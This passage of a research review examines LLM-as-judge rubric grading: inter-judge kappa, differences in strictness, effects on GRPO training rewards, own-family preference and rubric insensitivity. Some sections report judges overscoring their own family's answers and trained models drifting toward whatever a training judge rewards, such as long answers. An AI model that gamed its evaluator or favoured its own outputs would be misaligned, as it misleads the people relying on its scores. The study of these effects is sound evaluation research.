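Some of the highest agreement comes from software engineering. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can answer questions about a codebase, write tests for it, and restructure it without changing what it does. Professional software engineers wrote the rubrics, and every criterion is a yes/no check. Three experts reviewed the rubrics, and the researchers dropped any criterion that at least two experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

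Three judges applied the remaining criteria to the same responses, which gave 1,306 criterion-level judgments. Cohen's kappa was 0.84 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, 0.75 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.74 between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. If each judge passed about half of the criteria, a kappa of 0.74 would mean the two judges disagreed on roughly one in eight.

Random variation probably explains little of this disagreement. When Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers five times, the average kappa between runs was 0.98. The researchers also compared earlier versions of the three judges with 200 human verdicts. Kappa was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the versions differ, but judges from different families seem to agree with each other about as well as they agree with people.

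*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of open-ended questions about Chinese law, also with criteria written by experts. Legal practitioners and doctoral students wrote 12,337 pass/fail criteria for 649 questions, and an AI tool helped them repair some of the weaker rubrics. The researchers compared their main judge, Qwen3.6-27B, with three legal experts on individual criteria. It agreed with an expert 79% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.59. This agreement is clearly lower than in software engineering, which may be partly because Qwen3.6-27B is a fairly small model and partly because legal criteria may leave more to interpretation.

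### Criteria written by models

Machine-written criteria can produce similar agreement. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests how AI tutors respond to students who refuse a task, withdraw or become distressed. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 517 of the benchmark's 518 sets of criteria, using published case studies of what had helped particular students. Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 then judged 4,323 responses, each giving 12,617 verdicts. Kappa for single criteria was 0.77 between Gemini and each of the other judges, and 0.76 between GPT-5.5 and Claude.

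These figures provide the test that Siro and colleagues' published results lacked. GPT-5.5 and Claude agreed with Gemini very slightly more than with each other, so there is no sign that Gemini applied its own criteria in a way that judges from other families couldn't reproduce. The kappas are also about as high as those for the engineers' criteria, although the benchmarks differ in too many ways for a close comparison.

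The researchers also rebuilt part of the benchmark with GPT models and with Claude models in place of Gemini. From the same 75 papers, the GPT models produced 611 test items, the Claude models 448 and the Gemini models 350. Yet the Gemini-built version's ranking of the 11 tutors correlated at 0.943 with the Claude-built version's ranking and at 0.925 with the GPT-built version's. Changing only the judge gave correlations of 0.96 to 0.97.

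Agreement drops when some of the judges are weak. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, had DeepSeek-R1 write rubrics for medical consultations, with similar cases and physicians' criteria from HealthBench as examples. Six judges applied these rubrics to 200 answers, and the researchers compared five of them with GPT-4.1:

| Judge | Kappa with GPT-4.1, single criteria |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.653 |
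| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.585 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.465 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.415 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.235 |

Both GPT-OSS models agree with GPT-4.1 more closely than any Qwen model does. Total size can't fully explain this, since GPT-OSS-20B is smaller than Qwen3-30B-A3B. A shared family might, since GPT-4.1 and the GPT-OSS models all come from OpenAI. But the GPT-OSS models also reason before they answer, which could make them better judges with any rubric. A strong reasoning model from a third family would have helped to separate these explanations.

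A physician checked 60 of the 200 cases, which the researchers had chosen because the judges disagreed about them. The physician considered 90.7% of the criteria clinically meaningful. The kappa between the physician and GPT-OSS-120B was 0.58, which is respectable for contested cases.

For the overall score of an answer, the ICC was 0.55 for a single judge and 0.88 for the average of all six, an increase expected from averaging. The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.999 for single criteria and attributes it to skewed verdicts. This figure can't measure how well the judges agreed on those verdicts, because skew tends to lower chance-corrected measures, and alpha for pass/fail verdicts should be close to the average kappa between judges, which was only 0.44.

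Criteria that combine a requirement with a judgment of quality seem to be harder for judges to apply. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), Llama-4-Maverick derived research goals and rubrics from scientific papers, and Claude 4 Sonnet selected the ten best criteria for each goal. Machine learning experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good research plan. But when GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet graded plans, their majority verdict agreed only weakly with the experts' consensus (kappa = 0.30).

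In this grading scheme, a plan passes a criterion only if it addresses the criterion and the relevant part of the plan satisfies seven general guidelines, for example that it has no overlooked flaws and doesn't waste effort. The experts tended to pass a criterion if the plan addressed it even imperfectly, so part of the low kappa may reflect a difference in strictness. The low kappa also doesn't show that the three judges disagreed with each other, because all of them may have applied the guidelines more strictly than the experts did.

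### The same order, but different scores

Differences in strictness are easiest to see when several judges score a whole set of models. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which users state several requirements, often over several turns. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rubrics, modeling them on human-written rubrics for other prompts. Programs checked about a fifth of the criteria. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B each judged the rest, and a response passed only if it met every criterion.

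Changing the judge shifted a model's pass rate on the same responses by 7.1 points on average and by up to 8.7. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.97 between any two judges. Because Claude also wrote the criteria, it is unclear whether it is lenient in general or only with its own rubrics. Judges from the same family can also differ in strictness, as GPT-5.5 was almost always harsher than GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model.

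The legal benchmark shows the same pattern with expert-written criteria. Chen and colleagues had four judges score 18 models. Each score is the percentage of available points a model earned, averaged over all questions. The table shows five of the models, followed by two figures calculated from all 18.

| Model under test | Judge: Qwen3.6-27B | Judge: GPT-5 | Judge: GLM-5.1 | Judge: Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
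| Kimi K2.6 | 75.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 67.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 66.1 | 60.2 |
| LegalOne-8B | 65.1 | 63.8 | 64.0 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5 | 57.0 | 55.7 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.4 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 46.6 |
| Average of 18 models | 54.4 | 52.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 |
| Models with at least 60% | 12 | 9 | 10 | 6 |

The rankings by the other three judges correlated with Qwen's at 0.996 to 0.998. The correlation between Qwen's ranking and Kimi's is still 0.996 without the four weakest models, which all score below 20% and could have inflated it. Every judge ranks DeepSeek-R1 13th, although Qwen gives it 59.5% and Kimi gives it 46.6%.

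The Kimi K2.6 judge's scores are 9 points lower than the Qwen judge's on average, but the difference varies by model, from 5.7 points for the weakest to 12.9 for DeepSeek-R1. As a result, DeepSeek-R1 leads GPT-5.2 by 3 points with Qwen as the judge and by less than 0.1 with Kimi. Among the 14 stronger models, Kimi K2.6's own score drops the least when the judge changes from Qwen to Kimi, which may be a sign that Kimi favors its own family.

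Changing the judge can also change the order of two models that are close. GLM-5.1 is 0.8 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Qwen as the judge and about 3 points behind it with GPT-5. Wang and colleagues found a similar reversal on HealthBench-Hard, the most difficult part of HealthBench, for which physicians wrote the criteria. GPT-4.1 gave the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B 7.0 and the reasoning version 5.2, while GPT-OSS-120B gave them 8.1 and 10.6.

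Judges' rankings of models can therefore correlate highly even when the judges often disagree about individual responses, because each model's average covers hundreds or thousands of verdicts and errors in opposite directions cancel out. Any of these judges is usually reliable for choosing the best of several clearly different models, but this doesn't carry over to choosing the best of several answers to one question.

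### Pass marks

Even a small difference in strictness matters when there is a pass mark. A law firm that only considers models scoring at least 60% on the legal benchmark would consider 12 models with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge and six with Kimi K2.6. Kimi's scores are 9 points lower on average, but lowering its pass mark to 51% would still exclude DeepSeek-V3.2, which passes with Qwen. The firm would have to lower the mark to about 48% to get the same 12 models.

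Rules for combining criteria can magnify the difference between judges. In Xu and colleagues' conversations, a response has to meet every criterion to pass, and each task has about seven. If a judge passes a response on each of seven criteria 90% of the time, independently of the others, the response passes overall 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the time. With a more lenient judge that passes each criterion 92% of the time, the figure is 56%. Two points of extra leniency on each criterion thus become eight points on the final score, about the size of the differences the researchers found.

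*TutorCaseBench* uses the opposite rule, under which a response succeeds if it meets at least one criterion. With three independent criteria that a response meets 25% of the time, the success rate is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. If a more lenient judge raises the 25% to 27%, the success rate rises three points, to 61%. It would rise only two points if the final score were the share of criteria met. Requiring a response to meet every criterion makes a benchmark's absolute scores depend more on the judge, though there may be good reasons to require it, for instance because a refactoring that leaves half of the old code in place isn't finished.

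For the same reason, Raghavendra and colleagues advise developers to name the exact version of the judge when they report scores on their coding benchmark, and to compare models only under the same judge. Their codebase questions have 10.5 criteria each on average, and an answer must meet all of them to pass, so a single disputed criterion can determine the result.

### Training rewards

In training, a constant difference in strictness may do no harm at all. The studies of rubric-based training discussed here use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and compares them with each other. For an answer i with reward rᵢ, the model learns from

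Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the average reward of the answers to that prompt and σ is their standard deviation. If one judge rates four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the values of Aᵢ are identical, and so is what the model learns.

But a difference in strictness can sometimes hide differences between answers. Suppose the stricter judge rates four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other judge rates each a point higher, up to a maximum of 5. The second judge's ratings are 3, 4, 5 and 5, so the model no longer learns that the fourth answer is better than the third. With a single pass/fail criterion, a very strict judge may fail all the answers and a very lenient one may pass them all. In both cases every Aᵢ is zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

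Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured how much the choice of judge matters in practice. They trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the medical and science questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, using that study's machine-written rubrics. They varied only the judge, using five models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each judge read a whole rubric and gave the answer one overall rating.

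On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 0.257 and the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339. Training therefore gained between 3.9 and 8.2 points depending on the judge, a difference of 4.3 points. GPT-4o-mini graded this test and was also one of the five training judges, so the scores may favour models that had learned to satisfy it. GPQA Diamond avoids this problem because it is a multiple-choice science test with an answer key. Scores on it ranged from 0.345 to 0.406, although the researchers used only half of its questions for this comparison.

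The choice of judge also affected the length of the trained model's answers. Before training, about 4% of the model's answers to 1,000 HealthBench prompts reached a limit of 4,000 characters. That share rose to 16% after training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, and to 97% with GPT-OSS-120B. The rubrics were the same, so the judges must have differed in how much they rewarded length or the extra content that came with it.

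Averaging two judges' ratings doesn't necessarily help. A model trained on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings scored 0.307 on HealthBench, between the models trained on Gemini's ratings alone (0.296) and DeepSeek's alone (0.338). The score rose to 0.347 when the researchers left out the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges disagreed most. They set the reward for each of these answers to the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, which made its advantage (Aᵢ) zero.

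The harm from such strong disagreements depends on their cause. They would do little damage if one judge were more lenient by roughly the same amount on every answer, with random variation occasionally widening the gap. But if one judge overlooks serious faults that the other notices, faulty answers get average scores that are too high. For example, if one judge rates a faulty answer 2 and a sound one 4, while the other rates them 5 and 4, the averages are 3.5 and 4. The sound answer's lead shrinks from the first judge's two points to half a point.

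Goel and colleagues observed that when a model is trained on one judge's scores, those scores can diverge from another judge's, even when both judges use the same rubrics. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans, with a copy of the original model as the judge. The copy's scores kept rising. Claude 4 Sonnet's scores also rose at first but began to diverge after about 120 steps, so the researchers used the version from step 100.

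The two judges differed most clearly about whether plans made efficient use of money and effort. The Qwen judge's scores on this guideline rose, while Claude's fell. Their disagreement was a useful warning in this case, because the human experts' preferences fit Claude's verdict better. The experts preferred the trained model's plans overall in 70% of comparisons, but considered them more feasible in only 36%.

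Low agreement on single criteria doesn't always make a judge bad for training, though. In the medical study, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with different judges and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results on HealthBench-Hard. The untrained model scored 7.2. It reached 13.6 with Qwen3-4B as its judge, 14.6 with Qwen3-8B, 17.2 with GPT-OSS-20B and 17.9 with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The GPT-OSS-20B run was shorter, at 140 steps instead of 200. Qwen3-30B-A3B did best even though it agreed with GPT-4.1 less than Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-20B did. Training only requires a judge to tell better answers from worse ones on average, which it can do despite many mistakes on particular criteria.

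### What raises and lowers agreement

Who wrote the rubric seems to matter less than one might expect. Kappa was 0.74 to 0.84 with the engineers' criteria and 0.76 to 0.77 with Gemini's criteria for tutors. The judges' ability matters more, as the medical panel shows, and so do the criteria themselves and the responses being judged.

Kappa depends partly on how often responses fail the criteria. In the study by Xu and colleagues, any two judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 96% of the criteria, but kappa was only 0.53 to 0.64 because responses met about nine in ten criteria. For example, if two judges each mark 7% of the criteria as failed and agree on 95% of all verdicts, kappa is 0.62. Both judges then mark the same 4.5% as failed, and each marks another 2.5% as failed that the other passes, so they agree on fewer than half of the criteria that at least one of them marks as failed.

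Safety criteria are especially prone to this problem because a well-trained model rarely gives a dangerous answer. Two judges that agree on 95% of safety verdicts may still flag different answers as dangerous.

Judges also disagree about borderline responses, even when the criterion is precise. One question in the legal benchmark concerns two men involved in making and selling counterfeit cigarettes. A criterion worth 7 points requires the answer to say that they may be guilty of selling counterfeit goods or of counterfeiting a trademark. The answer mentioned that their conduct fitted such offences better than the offence in question, but Qwen3.6-27B rejected this as too indirect. The answer earned 31 of 38 points on the five criteria that Chen and colleagues print for this question, and a judge that accepted the remark would have given it all 38.

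Instructions to the judge can settle some of these cases in advance. Under the prompts for both the legal and coding benchmarks, a response needn't contain every example that follows "such as" in a criterion. If a criterion requires an agent to move code into a shared package and names one as an example, a different shared package will do. Under the legal prompt, judges must also reject an answer that is too general or that meets the criterion only after several steps of inference. Each judge still has to decide how much inference is too much, and the 9-point gap between Qwen and Kimi suggests that they decide this differently.

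Judges usually give the same grade less often when a rubric adds a middle grade, such as "partly met", because they can then disagree about two boundaries instead of one. Suppose two judges disagree on 10% of responses at the boundary between "not met" and "partly met", and on another 10% at the boundary between "partly met" and "met". They give the same grade to 80% of responses. If they only had to decide whether each response fully meets the criterion, they would agree on 90%. The middle grade may still be worth having when it carries useful information.

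Agreement can be lower still when judges have to apply a long document instead of a checklist. Zhang and colleagues asked judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whether answers complied with OpenAI's specification for its models, and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. People wrote that specification, so machine authorship can't explain the low agreement. A judge has to work out which of the document's many principles apply and what to do if they conflict, and the researchers had designed their queries to bring values into conflict. A rubric author makes many of these decisions in advance by turning a general standard into separate checks. This makes it easier for judges from different families to agree, but they all then apply the author's interpretation of the standard.

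## What judges bring besides the rubric: family preference and fixed habits of scoring

Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they followed the rubric. Nor does a judge's consistency across rubrics. If a developer replaces GPT-5's rubric with Claude's and a judge's scores hardly change, the two rubrics may require the same things, or the judge may be ignoring the rubric and scoring answers in much the same way whichever one it is given.

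Disagreement between judges can also mislead. If a Qwen judge gives Qwen's answers higher scores than a Gemini judge does, the two may interpret the criteria differently, or the Qwen judge may be showing own-family preference, a judge's tendency to score texts by its own model family higher than their quality warrants. This preference is distinct from the own-rubric advantage, which depends on who wrote the rubric rather than who wrote the text.

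### Criteria that a program can check

A judge's preference for its own family is hard to measure because the judge's own answers may really be better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can check. They used IFEval, whose 541 prompts contain instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Each LiveCodeBench criterion was that the code passes a particular test, which gave 5,685 criteria for 177 problems. Twelve models from five families wrote answers, and the same twelve models judged all the answers.

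The researchers took the criteria that the program marked as failed and counted how often a judge passed them anyway. They divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from other families. If a judge wrongly passes 30% of the failed criteria in its own answers and 20% in answers from other families, the ratio is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient to both has a ratio of 1. The table shows the largest judges, and its "family" columns exclude the judge's own answers.

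| Judge | IFEval, own | IFEval, family | LiveCodeBench, own | LiveCodeBench, family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.16 | 20.15 | 11.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 1.50 | 5.97 | 8.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.78 | 1.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

On IFEval, the ratio for a judge's own answers was above 1 for eleven of the twelve judges, but usually by so little that chance could explain it. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was clearly above 1 for eight judges.

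GPT-5 rarely made mistakes despite its ratio of 20, but the ones it made were concentrated in code by OpenAI models. It was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Because no rate can exceed 100%, a ratio of 20 means that GPT-5 wrongly passed at most 5% of the failed tests in code by unrelated models.

Some of this apparent preference may come from blind spots, since a model that overlooks a special case when it writes a program will probably overlook it again when it judges the program. Pombal and colleagues tried to rule out differences in difficulty by grouping answers by how hard the twelve judges found them and comparing only answers in the same group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and was zero in the easiest. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio dropped to 1.1 in the hardest group. But this grouping can't remove a blind spot that only one judge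 has. The wording of the criteria isn't the cause, because passing a test means the same thing for every judge.

Letting a judge reason for longer didn't help. Even a low reasoning setting raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval from 84% on its default setting to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.56.

Taking the majority vote of five judges, one from each family, helped more. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's code and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, where there was less to correct, none of the changes was statistically significant. A majority of five requires three votes, so whenever the committee wrongly passed a test, at least two judges from outside the GPT family had made the same mistake. GPT-5's errors therefore seem hard for other families to spot too, which probably accounts for part of its original ratio.

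The format of the judgment also affects how much judges favour their own answers. Nine open-weight judges favoured their own IFEval answers much more when they compared two answers directly than when they checked each answer against the criteria. Asking them for a single score produced about as much bias as checking against the criteria did. In Anand's experiment with system rankings, described earlier, judges agreed most in pairwise comparisons, so the format with the most agreement isn't necessarily the one with the least bias.

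No program can supply the correct verdicts for the medical conversations in HealthBench, so the researchers compared each judge with a majority vote of five judges. After they subtracted each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overscored its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B by nearly 11. Llama 4 Maverick scored its own answers about the same as the majority did. The bias was stronger for criteria that penalise an answer or concern communication or emergency referrals, and weaker for criteria about following instructions. Two rubrics for the same prompt could therefore produce different amounts of own-family preference, depending on their criteria.

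### The same answer, judged by different models

When no program can check the criteria, an experimenter can still compare how different judges rate the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models answered 620 medical questions, and each then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. For every answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the other seven judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and its own model places it third, the difference is 1.

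All eight judges favoured their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average was 1.22 positions with five explicit criteria and 1.26 with none, on a sample of 100 questions. Revealing the models' names slightly reduced the effect, from 1.24 to 1.15 on the same 200 questions, so the judges must be reacting to something in the answers themselves, such as their style or the kind of evidence they cite.

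The paper's experiment shows that five general criteria, such as "How easy is the response to verify?", made no difference to the ranking. This is not enough to support its conclusion that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference. The judges scored each criterion from 0 to 5 but were free to disregard their scores when they ranked the answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, perhaps because it is a strict scorer, but ranked them 2.2 positions higher.

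It is also unclear which judges were right, because the baseline is the other judges' opinion and the physicians' review is unfinished. A model that considers a certain kind of answer best will tend to write such answers and rank them highly. Consistently applying a different view of quality would therefore produce the same numbers as unfair favouritism.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily answer quality can distort a measurement of family preference. The study used four families of open-weight models from 2024 (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. The answers from a judge's own family always came from a different model than the judge. The table gives the answers' win rates, with ties counted as half a win.

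| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Own-family answers, own-family judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| Other families' answers, same judge | 0.460 | 0.501 |
| Own-family answers, judges from other families | 0.544 | 0.421 |

Comparing the first and third rows, which keeps the answers fixed, shows that the Qwen and Yi judges give their own families the same advantage, 0.076. Comparing the first two rows makes the Qwen judge seem strongly biased and the Yi judge not at all, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four families' and Yi's were the worst.

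The algebra is short. Write the support of judge j for family c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

where b_c is the general strength of the family's answers and γ_jc is the extra support from this judge. By definition, the γ for one family sum to zero over the four judges, as do the γ of one judge over the four families. Comparing a judge's support for its own family f with its support for the others gives 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff), which includes the strength of the answers. Comparing the judges' support for family f gives 4/3 × γ_ff, which doesn't.

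By this measure, the advantage was 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma, averaging 6.7. Awuni and colleagues also had people label some of the pairs, and the effect was as large after adjusting for these labels. Replacing the usual prompt, which contained a rubric, with a neutral one lowered the average only to 6.3 points.

Familiarity may explain much of the effect. For each answer, the researchers calculated the probability the judge assigned to its words. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per token (a word or part of a word) to text from their own family as to text from other families. Adding this measure to the regression reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that judges favour text because it is predictable to them, since a model may also learn in training to write the kind of text it has learned to rate as good.

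These judges were rather weak. Swapping the order of the two answers changed their choice of winner in 55% of cases. The researchers counted such cases as ties, so the true preference on those pairs could be larger than measured.

### Why some studies find no preference

Lin (2026) found the opposite in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort, then graded all the answers. Most of the questions had an official answer, scoring criteria or both. The table shows the average scores as a share of full marks.

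| | Answers by Luna | Answers by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: Luna | 0.874 | 0.886 |
| Judge: Sonnet | 0.861 | 0.864 |

The formula for the own-rubric advantage can also measure family preference if the writer of the answer replaces the writer of the rubric. The result is (0.874 + 0.864 − 0.886 − 0.861) / 2, or about −0.005, so judges scored the other family's answers very slightly higher. Scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.021 between judges from the same family and 0.039 between judges from different families. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, and general differences between judges accounted for 0.2%.

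This is a much better result for rubrics than the medical ranking, most likely because the judge had less to work out. Lin tested this on twelve of the questions by removing parts of the grading material. When the judge had the official answer but not the criteria, the ICC was 0.89, practically the same as with both (0.88). When it had neither, the ICC fell to 0.63 and scores rose by 0.074. Without an official answer to compare against, a judge has to solve the problem itself and is likely to accept its own kind of solution.

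The same explanation fits the contrast between IFEval and LiveCodeBench. Both have precise criteria, but a judge can find a comma by looking for it, whereas it has to work through a program to decide whether the code passes a test. Criteria therefore seem to protect against own-family preference when the judge can check them without relying on its own solution, which isn't possible for every precise criterion.

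Mathematical proofs fit the pattern less well. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) had seven judges grade university-level proofs by five models, and found almost no effect of a shared family (between −0.014 and +0.033). The rubrics were specific to each problem, but checking a proof still takes a lot of reasoning. Only four of the seven judges shared a family with any of the five models. Of these, only Gemini 3.0 Pro graded its own proofs, while the other three (GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3) graded other models from their family, which might have weakened the effect. However, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B were very generous to each other's code on LiveCodeBench, so this can't be the whole explanation.

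The scoring method also affects how much a judge's preference changes the results. The medical judges had to rank eight answers without ties, and five of the eight models had average ranks between 3.4 and 4.6. Among answers that close, a tiny preference can move an answer by several places. On the exam, most answers received close to full marks, so a judge had little room to favour its own.

Finally, Lin's experiment has only one model per family. Its "within a family" disagreement compares the same model at different levels of effort, so the increase from 0.021 to 0.039 may reflect a change of model as much as a change of family. With only two models, one model's preference for its own answers could also go unnoticed if the other marked its own answers down by the same amount. This is a real concern because preferences vary in strength. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol's was more than four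 times as strong as Claude Sonnet 5's.

Own-family preference matters most for a borrowed rubric when the new judge is from the same family as some of the models under test. The ranking can then change even if the rubric transfers well. A transfer study can avoid this problem by using texts written by people or by models from families that none of its judges belong to.

### Judges that hardly react to a different rubric

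Gonzalez and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the rubric while keeping the same judge. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted two rubrics for each problem, and mathematicians revised them. The expert rubric accepts a proof that skips steps a specialist would consider obvious. The course-specific rubric is stricter and penalises a proof for using advanced theorems without deriving them.

GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course-specific one, with average errors of 0.13 and 0.14. Average scores fell only slightly under the stricter rubric, from 0.957 to 0.926 for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs and from 0.883 to 0.866 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The researchers call this "rubric insensitivity" and attribute it to the judge's own standard for a rigorous proof, which the instructions hardly changed.

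Another explanation may be that few of the proofs used a forbidden theorem, in which case few scores should have changed even if the judge followed the rubric. People graded the proofs only under the expert rubric, so nobody knows how far the scores should have fallen under the stricter one. But the researchers report that the human graders often deducted heavily for such shortcuts anyway, so a judge that enforced the stricter rubric should have moved closer to the human scores, and GPT-5.2 Pro didn't.

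Human-written criteria made every judge in *RubricBench* far more accurate, so judges don't ignore rubrics in general. Those criteria could point to something the judge had missed, whereas the stricter proof rubric told the judge to reject something it would otherwise accept. It may be easier to add to a judge's standard than to override it. If so, a rubric from another model will have the least effect where the two models disagree about quality, which is where a transfer study needs it to have one.

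Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how well a judge's verdicts can be predicted without seeing the answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, judged answers by four models against the physicians' criteria in HealthBench. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict each verdict from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on passes and on fails so that guessing gives 50%, was between 80% and 88%.

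Even a perfect judge would produce a similar result, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. In the same way, a teacher can often tell, without reading any answers, which exam questions most students will fail.

To separate these explanations, Bagaria and colleagues reversed the meaning of 1,000 criteria and kept the answers the same. The judge changed its verdict for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. In nearly all the other cases, it failed the answer under both versions. This can be correct when the two versions are opposites, since an answer that doesn't mention seeing a doctor fails both "advises the user to see a doctor" and "advises the user against seeing a doctor". The result is worse if the reversed criteria were plain negations, because an answer must always meet either a criterion or its negation.

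Changing the answer is a fairer test. For each of 493 criteria, another model wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of cases, got both wrong in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in 44.4%. Random verdicts would give 25%, 25% and 50%. This judge did respond to the answers, but not very reliably, and a current model would presumably do much better.

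The result matters for transfer because judges that barely read the answers can still agree if some criteria sound easy and others sound hard. Suppose half of the criteria sound easy and half sound hard, and two judges independently pass each easy-sounding criterion with 90% probability and each hard-sounding one with 10% probability. They will agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the verdicts. Each judge passes half of all criteria, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.64, which is higher than some of the kappas reported for real panels.

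Judges that looked only at the criteria would give every tested model the same score, because all the models answer the same questions under the same criteria. Such judges couldn't have produced the correlations of 0.96 and above between judges' rankings on the legal, tutoring and instruction-following benchmarks. To rule out this problem for single criteria, one would have to measure how well judges agree across several answers scored on the same criterion.

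Scales bring habits of their own. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, turned the numbers around, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and left the descriptions unchanged. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same verdict with the opposite number. Because judges also vary from run to run, the researchers compared the result with how often a judge repeated its own score under the normal scale. Three judges' results for news summaries were:

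| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same verdict on the reversed scale | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |

Reversing the scale caused extra disagreement in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. For most judges, though not GPT-5.4, the effect on summary scores was smallest for faithfulness to the source and larger for coherence and relevance, which have no such reference. Almost every rubric uses high numbers for good texts, so the habit of linking high numbers with quality goes unnoticed in ordinary use. Judges that share this habit may agree partly because they expect a good text to get a 4, however the rubric defines a 4. Averaging the scores from both directions reduces the dependence on either one, and raised accuracy in 17 of 21 tests on paired answers. Kim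 and colleagues didn't test pass/fail criteria, which have no scale to reverse.

One criterion can also influence how a judge scores another. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve judges scored several aspects of each essay at once. They differed in strictness by up to 219 points out of 1,000, and their scores for different aspects were more alike than the essays' overall quality could explain, which educational researchers call a halo effect. Scoring each aspect in a separate request halved this effect. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a judge's verdict on one criterion changes depending on which other criteria are in the prompt. The same judge can therefore reach different verdicts on a criterion that two models word identically, because each model placed it in a different list.

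## Whether agreement shows shared concepts of quality

If a GPT judge and a Claude judge give nearly every essay the same score for "coherence", they may be using the same concept of coherence, or they may both be rewarding tidy paragraphs regardless of what the sentences say. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because two judges can use the same concept and still give different scores if one is stricter or if only one detects that an essay contradicts itself.

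### Three explanations and what each predicts

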